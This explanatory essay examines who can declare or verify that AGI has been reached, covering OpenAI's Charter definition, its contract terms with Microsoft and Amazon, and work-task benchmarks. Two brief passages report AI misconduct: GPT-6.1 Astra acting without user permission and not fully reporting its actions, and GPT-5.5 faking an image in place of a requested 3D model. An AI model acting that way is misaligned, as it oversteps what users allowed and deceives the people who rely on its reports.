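# Who decides that AGI has been reached, and whether the claim can be verified

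## What declaring AGI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broadly human-level or better ability that can take on new kinds of task, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 in a discussion of automated military production, and the AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it from around 2002. Researchers have never agreed on its exact meaning. This mattered little while AGI was a distant research goal, but it matters more now that companies write the term into contracts and raise money by promising to build it.

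OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has more at stake in the term "AGI" than any other company. Its 2018 Charter says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify, among other things, which work counts or which humans the systems must outperform. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later restructured its business into a for-profit company, dropping the word "safely" from its mission statement along the way, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). The nonprofit parent still exists as the OpenAI Foundation. Microsoft has funded OpenAI since 2019 and was still its largest investor in early 2026.

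### Capability, claim, declaration, verification

Someone who says that AGI has arrived may be talking about a capability, a claim, a declaration or a verification, and people easily confuse the four. A capability is something the system has or lacks regardless of what anyone says, and the system may have it for months before a tester finds the right way to elicit it. A claim is a statement by anyone that the system has the capability. A declaration is a statement that a particular system is AGI, made by a person or body claiming the authority to make it. It is usually meant to have a consequence, such as ending a licence. Verification is a check by an outsider who is free to reject the claim.

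At the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a Tech Trenches newsletter piece that draws on reporting by Axios. He added that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract.

The October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft separated declaring AGI from verifying it. OpenAI would declare AGI, and an independent expert panel would then verify the declaration (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

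Any of the four can occur without the others. A developer could keep quiet about a capable system because a declaration would attract regulators. A panel could confirm a declaration and be wrong about the system. Some of Microsoft's rights would still have ended on the panel's finding, so the choice of judge can move property between companies even if scientists never agree.

### What a declaration could set off

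The most concrete consequences of declaring AGI are contractual. Until April 2026, Microsoft held exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology that a verified declaration of AGI would have ended. The companies have since rewritten the terms, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", in wording Willison quotes.

A second contract may still contain something similar. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion of it by the end of March and $35 billion later. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* uses securities filings to explain the terms. Amazon may buy the remaining shares at any time, but it must buy them if OpenAI lists on the stock market or if a certain milestone is met. The milestone would oblige Amazon to pay within five business days, and the companies redacted its definition.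 During the negotiations, The Information reported that the $35 billion might depend on a listing or an AGI milestone, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then told CNBC: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a signal that the redacted milestone is something other than AGI. That may well be right, but Altman's statement doesn't rule out a payment that falls due at AGI, and the public filing doesn't show what the milestone is.

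OpenAI's Charter also includes promises to the world at large. OpenAI commits to using any influence it obtains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all. It also promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI says it is worried that the last stage of development could become a race that leaves no time for safety precautions. It leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but says a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

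This promise takes effect before AGI exists, and it depends on a rival's progress. Somebody has to judge that the rival shares the right values, takes safety seriously and is close to AGI. The promise covers only a rival that gets close "before we do", so it would no longer apply once OpenAI had built AGI itself. An OpenAI declaration of AGI, if people accepted it, would therefore release OpenAI from its best-known commitment to step aside. This is an interpretation of the text, and OpenAI has not had to test it.

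It is hard to say whether the Charter's promise still binds OpenAI. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an earlier OpenAI strategy essay, listed the promise and a cap on shareholders' returns among the features of the company's structure that aligned its incentives with a good outcome. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) kept the mission but left out the promise. He wrote only that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" before going further. He also undertook to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but did not mention this change. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that the commitment had ended, and in June OpenAI (2026) named the new principles as the guide to its work. However, the Charter was still on the company's website in August 2026, with the promise included.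 Most likely, OpenAI no longer plans around the promise but has not withdrawn it.

Investors are another audience for a declaration of AGI. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI said in June 2026 it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. A company preparing to list its shares has reason to care what buyers believe about AGI. J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration in Mexico, argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also determines when a company can say "we have arrived", and that this moment moves valuations and triggers or defers regulation. The argument is plausible, but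 Aguilera Briones does not measure the effect on valuations in the paper.

OpenAI has proposed rules that would need a similar judgement. *People must remain in control of the future*, which it published in November 2026, proposes shared safety standards and argues for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. A government that adopted such a limit would need somebody to judge how capable a given system is relative to people, and companies would stand to gain or lose money depending on the answer.

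### What would make it a clean event

Some of these consequences would be easy to administer if reaching AGI were like a company listing its shares on a stock exchange. From here on, a "clean event" is one that meets four conditions: someone has fixed the criterion in advance, there is a test whose result independent evaluators would agree on, the event has a date, and the affected parties accept the judge.

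Each condition prevents a particular dispute. If a developer can write the criterion afterwards, it can base it on whatever its system turned out to do well. If evaluators would disagree about the result, the verdict depends on which of them the parties hire. Without a date, nobody can say when a licence ended or a payment fell due. A party that never accepted the judge will treat a verdict it dislikes as just another opinion.

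Amazon's other trigger comes close to the ideal. If OpenAI files for a listing confidentially and notifies Amazon, Amazon must buy every remaining share within four weeks of the notice or five business days after the public S-1, whichever is later. The companies wrote the public S-1 into their agreement months before any filing. Anyone can check the SEC's public database to see whether the document has been filed and on what date. Amazon and OpenAI both accept that record, and if one of them refuses to meet its obligations, the other may ask a court to compel it.

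Anthropic, a rival AI developer, made such a filing in October 2026. AP's *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* gives the day, the exchange and the length of the document (335 pages). There was no doubt that the company had filed, although its value remained uncertain. OpenAI's confidential submission in June was less clear-cut, since outsiders had only the company's word for it.

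The trigger in OpenAI's promise to assist a safer project fails all four conditions. OpenAI called it typical and left the details for later, so the criterion isn't fixed. The trigger also depends on a forecast that the rival's chance of success is better than even. Two competent forecasters with the same evidence can put that chance at 40% and 60%, and the promise would bind only on the second estimate. The odds could also drift past one half on no particular day. The Charter names no judge, so in practice OpenAI decides whether it owes the help, and the rival has no way under the Charter to demand it.

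A criterion for AGI can be easy to check without being relevant. The 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is a tempting proxy for human-level ability because it is easier to check. But a company could reach that figure with a very popular product that fell well short of human ability, or miss it with a system that had the ability but cost too much to run.

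### Five questions about the judge

People can accept or reject a judge for several reasons, and Aguilera Briones offers a framework for examining that condition. Aguilera Briones first scores a definition of AGI on five technical points: whether anyone can test it, how much breadth it demands, what it requires about autonomy, whom it compares the system with and whether its meaning stays stable over time. Aguilera Briones then separately audits the arrangement for applying the definition, using five questions, and answers them for the Charter definition.

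1. Who wrote the criterion? OpenAI did, a laboratory with an interest in the result.
2. Who gains from the verdict? OpenAI could gain from either one. Saying that AGI has arrived helps a company raise money, and saying that it has not may spare the company regulation and contractual trouble. The audit records professional and intellectual interests too, but keeps them apart from financial ones, so that a scholar's attachment to a theory does not pass for a conflict of interest.
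3. Who certifies that a system has met the criterion? The Charter gives nobody the job.
4. Who can check the verdict, or appeal against it? Nobody outside OpenAI has a right to do either.
5. Who may revise the criterion, and what must they disclose? OpenAI may, through an internal procedure that it has not published.

Aguilera Briones deliberately keeps these answers out of the technical scores. An author with a stake in the verdict can still write a good definition, and gaining from a verdict does not show that it is false. But a precise, well-built test can also make a judge with a stake in the result look more credible, and a single combined score would hide that. One person chose the framework's definitions, wrote its scoring rules and did the scoring, and no second rater has yet tried to reproduce the results. This weakens the scores more than the five questions, most of which a reader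 can answer from public documents.

The answers can also change separately, so each needs a date. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft brought in the expert panel, which changed who could check a declaration, but OpenAI still made it. Six months later, the companies cut the link between their payments and technological progress, which left the panel with much less to decide.

They could do all this because they were the two parties to the contract. As Aguilera Briones points out, the public could neither read the full contract nor appeal a finding under it, and a government that borrowed the same threshold for its own rules would have had no say when the companies revised it. So who counts as "the parties it affects" depends on the consequence at issue. A panel that suits both companies may be enough to settle a software licence between them. But a rival laboratory that wanted OpenAI's help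 under the Charter would have had no part in choosing that panel, and neither would someone buying OpenAI shares because of its finding.

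## What OpenAI's definition leaves open

The obvious fixed criterion for deciding whether AGI has been reached is the definition in OpenAI's Charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone applying it would first have to make choices that OpenAI has not made in public, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. Aguilera Briones writes that most definitions of AGI carry "hidden parameters" of this kind. For instance, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and how much access and effort to allow.

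### "Highly autonomous systems"

Autonomy comes in degrees, because people can choose a system's task, supply the background, answer questions halfway through and check the result. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman imagined a software engineering agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would still need "lots of human supervision and direction". Judges could disagree about whether this agent is highly autonomous, since it would do the engineering itself but need people to direct it.

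A person can also help a system less visibly, by supplying background. In an interview published as *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), Brockman called current models remarkably capable "if you give it all the context". Finding out what the client wants, or which spreadsheet is current, takes up a good part of many office jobs, so a system that needs a person to do this beforehand has done only part of the work.

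Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), an opinion column, separates AI that does well-specified tasks under human supervision from AI that can be left alone, like an employee with the office keys. The columnist thinks people who say AI has reached human level almost always mean the supervised kind. The column also mentions GPT-6.1 Astra, a model whose release OpenAI halted in September 2026. Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, said that in tests the model sometimes went ahead without the user's permission and did not always properly report what it had done. The Charter's wording allows autonomy to mean either acting without help, which such a model does readily, or being fit to leave unsupervised, which the same behaviour counts against.

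The Charter's definition uses the plural "systems", so a group of specialised programs could qualify together. A thousand programs, each better than people at one kind of work, might cover most of the economy. Read literally, the definition would count them as AGI, even though none of them could take on a new kind of task and most researchers would not call any of them general. The word "general" is in the name but not in the definition, which relies on the word "most" to require breadth. A judge would also have to decide what counts as one system, such as whether a model is still a single system when it keeps notes in a separate file or calls on other programs.

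### "Outperform humans"

A system can beat a person on quality, speed or cost without beating them on all three. Suppose a machine translation arrives in seconds for a few cents but has one more mistake per page than a professional's. Most buyers would prefer it for a restaurant menu but not for a merger contract. A system may also do better work than people on a typical day but make a ruinous mistake once in 500 jobs, which no employer would tolerate in an accountant.

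Software can also be copied. Altman asks readers to picture 1,000 or a million of his imagined engineers. A million mediocre copies will produce more than any single person, so the judge has to decide whether to compare one copy with one worker, or as many of each as the same budget buys. Taken strictly, "outperform" also means that a system exactly as good as human workers at everything would not be AGI.

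The definition also doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform. The median adult can't perform surgery or draft a patent, so beating the median adult at those jobs means little. Beating the median surgeon is much harder, and beating the best one is harder still. Brockman asked his audience, mostly startup founders, whether anyone there felt better at writing software than GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model at the time. Someone evidently did, at writing kernels, the low-level routines that run on AI chips. Whether the model outperformed humans at software would therefore depend on whether it was compared with a typical programmer or with that person.

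The judge must also decide whether the people in the comparison may use the AI system under test as a tool. If they may, the system working alone must beat a person working with it, which it can do only if the person's contribution makes the result worse. If they may not, the system is compared with people who work without AI, and such people are becoming rare. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* that Altman predicted in March 2026 that chief executives and top scientists would become unable to do their jobs without relying heavily on AI. If that happened, testers would have to find people willing to work without it, and those people would be out of practice.

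### "Most economically valuable work"

"Most" presumably means more than half, but OpenAI has not said half of what. A judge could count tasks, occupations, hours or wages. Altman prefers tasks to jobs. Storyboard18's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says AI could replace 40% of human tasks* (2025) reports him telling the German newspaper Die Welt that AI might do 30 to 40 percent of today's tasks, and its headline gives the date as 2030. That is less than "most" if tasks are simply counted, but Altman was talking about the work AI will do, which may be less than the work it could do.

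Expert forecasts show how much the unit can matter. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which the median expert expected unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The same experts did not give even odds to the full automation of labour until 2116, 69 years later, though the two questions sound almost equivalent. The forecasts are now old, and the experts may have thought about the two questions differently.

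Nothing in the Charter excludes physical work, so nursing, farming and bricklaying count on a plain reading. OpenAI's executives tend to describe a narrower range of work. In his essay, Altman imagines agents "in every field of knowledge work", and Brockman spoke of "all computer work". The Charter also leaves unclear whether unpaid work counts. Cooking and caring for children at home are valuable, and many families pay someone to do them, but a parent who does them earns no wage.

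### An invented economy

The table shows how these choices interact in an invented economy with only five occupations. A system outperforms people at bookkeeping, programming and legal work, but cannot clean buildings or deliver parcels. The last column gives the shares after a fall in prices, which the next paragraphs explain.

| Occupation (invented) | Share of hours | Pay per hour | Share of value at first | Share of value after the price fall |
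|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 40% | $15 | 18.6% | 39.4% |
| Parcel delivery | 25% | $20 | 15.5% | 32.8% |
| Bookkeeping | 15% | $40 | 18.6% | 7.9% |
| Programming | 12% | $60 | 22.4% | 9.4% |
| Legal work | 8% | $100 | 24.8% | 10.5% |

Two lawyers could agree on everything the system can do and still disagree about whether it meets OpenAI's definition. The system passes if work is counted by occupation, because it outperforms people in three out of five, or 60 percent. It fails if work is counted by hours, because those three occupations take up only 35 percent of working time. It passes if work is counted by wages, because the three occupations account for $2,120 of the $3,220 that every 100 hours of work cost in this economy, or about 66 percent. A judge who left out physical work would find that the system outperforms people at everything that remains.

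Now suppose the system takes over its three occupations and competition cuts the price of their work by 80 percent. People buy the same amount of everything as before, and cleaners and couriers earn the same as before. The $2,120 for the three occupations falls to $424, and the total falls to $1,524. The system's share of economic value is now about 28 percent. The system itself hasn't changed, but it fails the wage test it used to pass because its work has become cheaper. A price fall of just over 48 percent would have been enough.

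The example's 80 percent fall is modest by Altman's figures. In *Three Observations* he estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI drops about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, prices would fall 80 percent in a little over eight months if sellers passed on the whole saving. Lichtenberg reports that Altman has also said he wants AI to become "too cheap to meter" and that GDP might plummet in a permanently deflationary world.

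Cheaper work might attract more buyers. If people bought about 2.6 times as much bookkeeping, programming and legal work, the system's share would rise back above half. But the verdict would then depend on demand for these services, which is odd for a test of machine ability. It would also be a poor basis for a contract, because a system could qualify as AGI and lose that status within a year.

### Choosing a year

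The remedy is to weigh each kind of work by its hours and wages in a fixed base year. Economists do something similar when they compare output across decades at constant prices. Anyone could check the weights against published statistics. In the invented economy, the system would stay at 66 percent after the price fall.

With the old weights, however, the test gradually stops describing the economy people live in. Suppose the displaced bookkeepers and lawyers move into a new occupation that the system can't do, and after ten years it employs half the workforce. The test would ignore this occupation but still give full weight to work that nobody pays for any more. The result becomes absurd if the base year is early enough. If it were 1800, when most people worked the land, modern farm machinery would be credited with much of the economy's work, and only the requirement of autonomy would stop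 it from counting towards AGI.

Updating the weights every few years would account for new occupations, but also for the falling prices. Somebody also has to pick the year, and OpenAI could argue for 2018, when it wrote the Charter, or for the year of the declaration, knowing by then which suited it. Altman recognised part of the difficulty in August 2025, when he told CNBC, whose report Newsio (2025) republished, that a definition based on doing much of the world's work is problematic because work keeps changing. A fixed year is probably still better for a contract with a limited term, provided the parties agree on it before anyone knows the result. It suits a charter meant to guide a company "throughout" the development of AGI much less well.

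### In defence of the definition

The best reason to define AGI by work, despite these gaps, is that people can observe work. An employer can see whether the accounts balance without settling whether the bookkeeping system understands money, is conscious or has anything like a mind. Philosophers have long argued about those questions without resolving them. Alan Turing avoided them in 1950 by replacing the question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test of whether people can tell it from a human in conversation. Brockman praises that move in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, and the Charter definition takes the same approach with a more demanding test.

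Work is also what many of the people affected care about. A government planning for unemployment needs to know which jobs machines can do, and it can't learn that from a theory of intelligence. The gaps in the definition matter only for systems of intermediate ability. A chess program fails under any reading, and a system that did every job better and more cheaply than the best specialists, with no help, would pass under nearly any. OpenAI wrote the definition for a mission statement, where vagueness about intermediate cases does little harm.

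This is a good defence of the choice of subject, but a weaker defence of using the definition to decide when AGI has been reached, because a developer with a financial interest in declaring AGI is likely to do so in the middle of the range. Work is also observable, but people may not have observed enough of it to apply the definition. Aguilera Briones used sources from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI against several families of definitions. The result for the economic family was inconclusive because the sources lacked the necessary evidence of machines actually substituting for human labour. Researchers have since begun to measure AI on real work tasks.

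### Later versions

OpenAI and its executives have restated the definition many times. A footnote in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system". The singular would close one gap by excluding a collection of specialised programs. Time later quoted this version as the one OpenAI had historically used, although the Charter still has the plural. OpenAI did not explain the change and may not have meant anything by it. The main text of the same document describes the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system", which makes it even harder to say when OpenAI would have completed it.

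Altman has come closest to saying which humans AGI should be compared with. He likened it to "a median human that you could hire as a coworker" in a September 2023 New York magazine profile, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire*. This is more specific than "humans", but it is unclear whether the median covers all adults or only the people an employer would consider for the job. It also sets a lower standard, since the system would only have to equal a human coworker rather than outperform one.

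Other versions loosen the definition or change its subject:

- *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the earlier strategy essay, has "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". OpenAI dropped both work and autonomy here, and "smarter" brings back the arguments about intelligence that the Charter had avoided.
- Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described a system that can generalise and take over human work in many areas, according to The Decoder. She put generality back in but replaced "most" with "many".
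- *Three Observations* has a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" in the same passage, and a footnote assured readers that he did not intend to alter the definitions governing the relationship with Microsoft.
- In September 2026, Brockman told Stratechery that the real question was whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs. He did not mention a share of the economy.

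OpenAI also tried replacing the single threshold with five levels. Fortune (2024) described the levels, which the company had shown its staff: conversational chatbots, human-level problem solving, agents that take actions, AI that aids invention, and AI that does the work of an entire organisation. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports that Altman later said each level has people who would call it AGI, and that he hoped the levels would give a more specific sense of progress than a yes or no. They may well do that, but they can't settle whether AGI has been reached unless OpenAI says which level counts as AGI.

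Altman used the term AGI twice in the principles of April 2026 without defining it. He also set the goal of putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible, without explaining what would make an AI truly general. Four days later, an interviewer asked Brockman whether OpenAI had a formal definition. Brockman said "we do have a formal definition," and added that everyone has their own intuitions about AGI and that in his view the company was about 80 percent of the way there. He didn't say what the 80 percent measured. In the invented economy, the same system could score 60, 35 or 66 percent, depending on the measure.

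OpenAI has since suggested a more exact measure for its proposed limits on superintelligence. It favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, used alongside other evaluations. Testers can calculate perplexity without deciding what a cleaner's hour is worth or which year's economy to use. But OpenAI has not said what level of perplexity would count as AGI, and perplexity does not directly show which jobs a model can do.

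## Measuring economically valuable work

The most direct way to find out which paid work a system does better than people is to give both the same work and compare the results. To do this for a whole economy, a judge would list the work that employers and clients pay for, decide how much each kind should count, and draw assignments from the list at random. Experienced workers would do each assignment under normal conditions. The system would get the same instructions and files and no further help. People who buy or supervise that kind of work would then compare the two results without knowing which was which, using a standard the judge had set in advance.

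Nobody has run this test in full, partly because much paid work is physical. Since autumn 2025, several groups have built smaller versions that cover only work people do on computers.

### Single tasks

OpenAI released its version, GDPval, in September 2025. To choose the work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations that pay the most in total wages. They took each occupation's tasks from a US Department of Labor database and had an OpenAI model label each task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, with important and frequent tasks counting for more. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

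Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, based on work they had done. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. OpenAI published 220 tasks, five per occupation, and the main scores come from these. Half of them take an expert five hours or less, but a few take much longer, which raises the average to 9.5 hours.

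To grade a task, another expert from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled results. The model wins if the expert prefers its result to the professional's, and ties if the expert finds them equally good. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of its comparisons. In the team's cost analysis, OpenAI's own GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0 percent, and the older GPT-4o had 12.5 percent. OpenAI has a stake in its own test's results, so the fact that a competitor came first makes the test more credible.

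A win-or-tie score is easy to misread because ties count for both sides, so two equally good workers can both score above 50 percent. For example, if two equally good accountants did the same tasks, graders might prefer the first in 45 percent of cases, the second in 45 percent and neither in 10 percent. Each accountant would have a win-or-tie score of 55 percent. A model that scored 50 percent against either of them might look equally good but would be slightly worse.

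The score also doesn't show how bad the losses were. OpenAI asked other experts to re-examine a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 29 percent of GPT-5's results in this sample as unfit for use, including about 3 percent of the sample that would have been catastrophic, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis. In another 23 percent, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's result. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If these shares hold for all of GPT-5's losses, about four in five of its results across all tasks were good enough to use, and roughly one in 55 would have been catastrophic. An employer might accept those rates for marketing work but not in a hospital.

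These scores are more than a year old, and newer models very probably do better. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI left GDPval out of both GPT-6 Astra's launch announcement and its system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, although it published results on many other tests. At launch, outsiders therefore could not compare Astra with professionals on GDPval, the OpenAI test closest to the Charter's wording. OpenAI may have disliked the result, or may have thought the test no longer distinguished between its newest models.

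### Whole projects

Two other tests use larger pieces of work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released one of them, the Remote Labor Index, in October 2025. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) bought finished projects from freelancers, mostly on the online marketplace Upwork, together with the brief and files needed for each job. The 240 projects include animated advertisements, architectural drawings, product designs and data analysis. They took freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, and their median price was $200.

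An AI agent (a model that can use software and take many steps in a row) gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three evaluators then compare the two results, knowing which one is the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if most of them think its result satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. It earned a smaller share of the available money, $1,720 of $143,991, or 1.2 percent, because the projects it completed paid less than average. Across agents, evaluators found that 36 percent of the results were incomplete and 18 percent had corrupt or unusable files. In one typical failure, the client asked for an eight-minute video and the agent delivered eight seconds.

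Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from mid-2026, reports 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 percent for the same company's Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of the improvement may come from the center's better setup, which let agents work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications and had a second agent criticise each result before it was submitted. The update did not cover GPT-6 Astra.

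Astra does have a score on the other test, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026). The test has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, collected from professionals who submitted past projects that had taken them days or weeks. The agent works on a virtual computer with the software an expert would use, and might have to lay out a circuit board or analyse brain scans. A program checks most results against a reference that the agent can't see. Many tasks also have a condition that the agent must meet to score at all. For example, it gets zero if its instructions for a cutting machine would make the tool collide with something, however accurate the rest of the work is.

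In the original paper, the best combination of model and software fully passed 24.0 percent of the public tasks. No combination passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. By late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* with 45.9 percent, and GPT-6 Astra ranked fourth with 42.6 percent. The new version has a different set of 122 public tasks, so the rise from 24.0 percent is partly due to the change in tasks.

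Astra's score corresponds to 52 of the 122 tasks, which is less than "most". But it doesn't show that Astra is worse than people at this work, because the checks compare its output with a fixed reference that a second professional might not always match either. The number of tasks is also small. Even if they were a random sample of professional computer work, Astra's true pass rate could be anywhere from about 34 to 51 percent, so it might still pass half.

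### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0 percent on GDPval and succeeded on 1.7 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both tests were released in autumn 2025, and the table shows how their designs differ.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the work | Tasks that professionals wrote, based on their own work | Finished projects, mostly freelance | Finished professional projects |
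| Size at launch | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects | 1,490 tasks, 150 of them public |
| Human time | Average 9.5 hours (public tasks) | Average 28.9 hours | Hours to weeks |
| Judge | Experts in the occupation, grading blind | Three trained evaluators | Mostly automatic checks |
| Success | Expert prefers the model's result or finds it equal | As good as the professional's, and a client would accept it | Result passes every check |
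| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% | 24.0% |

GDPval probably has a stricter standard than the Remote Labor Index. A GDPval grader can reject a usable result because the professional's was a little better, while evaluators for the Remote Labor Index are supposed to reject a result for lower quality only if a reasonable client would turn it down. On the rough estimate above, four in five of GPT-5's GDPval results were usable, which makes the gap between the tests even wider.

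Length seems a more promising explanation, since a longer project gives an agent more chances to go wrong, but the evidence is mixed. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the Center for AI Safety found that agents were at least as likely to succeed on projects that had taken a person many hours as on short ones. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or try out a video game as it ran, which a skilled person does quickly.

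This suggests that the kind of work matters more than the amount. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. Language models are good at these tasks and can check a written report by reading it. To check an animation or a 3D model of a ring, an agent has to open it in the right program and inspect it as a client would, for example by viewing the ring from several sides. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not check their work and fix mistakes.

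Scores also depend heavily on whether graders give credit for partly finished tasks. On the newer version of Agents' Last Exam, Astra averages 73.1 percent with partial credit and 42.6 percent when only complete tasks count. A project that is three-quarters finished may save a professional a lot of time, so partial credit is suited to measuring whether AI is useful. But a client would still have to hire someone to finish the project, so counting only complete tasks is better suited to measuring whether AI can replace the worker.

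### From task to job

A high score on separate tasks doesn't show that a system can do a whole job, because the tasks in a job usually depend on each other. Suppose a job has 20 linked tasks, such as the steps in preparing a company's annual accounts, and a system succeeds at each one 90 percent of the time. If the successes are independent and one failure spoils the whole job, the system has about a 12 percent chance (0.9^20) of finishing it. To finish half of such jobs, the system would need to succeed at each task 96.6 percent of the time, and to finish 90 percent of them, about 99.5 percent.

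Checking and retrying can change this a lot. The table assumes that the checker never rejects good work and that a retry normally has the same 90 percent chance of success as the first attempt.

| What happens after a failure | Success per task | Success on all 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 90% | 12% |
| The checker notices half the failures, one retry | 94.5% | 32% |
| The checker notices every failure, one retry | 99% | 82% |
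| The checker notices every failure, two retries | 99.9% | 98% |
| The checker notices every failure, unlimited retries, but half the failed tasks can never succeed | 95% | 36% |

The last row is probably closer to what happens with difficult work. A system that makes a calculation error may get it right the next time, but one that has misunderstood the client's request will make the same mistake again. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of one agent, Opus 4.7 running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, and found that roughly three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Retrying with the same understanding wouldn't fix many of those failures.

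The result also depends on the assumption that failures are independent. If failures cluster, so that the system does everything right for nine clients and everything wrong for the tenth, it finishes 90 percent of jobs with the same 90 percent success rate per task. Real work lies somewhere between these cases. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test of long tasks on a computer's command line, cites research in which small errors built up over a long run even though the systems seemed competent at short tasks. But the flat results from the Remote Labor Index are a reason not to apply the 12 percent figure to every kind of job. People make mistakes too, but they are useful partly because they notice when something has gone wrong. A worker who got each task right 95 percent of the time and never checked anything would finish only 36 percent of these jobs.

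Checking a model's work also takes time, which Patwardhan and colleagues estimated at an average of 109 minutes per task. Suppose a professional gives a task to a model, reviews the result and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, w is the chance that the professional accepts the result, and H is the time the professional would need alone, which averaged 404 minutes. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and had a w of 39.0 percent, so the expected total is about 360 minutes. That would save the professional only 11 percent of the time, even though GPT-5 produced its results 90 times faster than the experts.

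If the professional instead keeps asking the model until it produces something acceptable, the expected time becomes (M + R)/w, or about 291 minutes for GPT-5. GPT-4o's results were so rarely good enough that even a single attempt would have slowed the professional down. These estimates may be too pessimistic, since a professional would learn to give better instructions after each failure. But they also leave out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

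It is hard to call a system "highly autonomous" when a person spends nearly two hours reviewing each task. An automatic checker would avoid this problem if it were reliable. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index, and it accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's results, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 percent. People had therefore rejected at least 65 percent of the results it accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to have modelled in 3D, and a checker would have to open the 3D file to notice.

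### What the samples leave out

All three tests cover only part of "economically valuable work". GDPval's 44 occupations come from a list of 831 for which OpenAI calculated total wages. The selection favours large, well-paid, digital occupations in large sectors, which is reasonable if the aim is to cover as much of total wages as possible with few tasks. Up to 40 percent of the tasks in an occupation can still be non-digital, and GDPval leaves those out. It has five public tasks per occupation, which are too few to represent the full range of work in a career.

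The Remote Labor Index is based on the freelance market and covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It excludes work that requires talking with the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. It also excludes work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Freelance projects are also unusual in that the client has already turned a vague need into a written brief before the freelancer starts.

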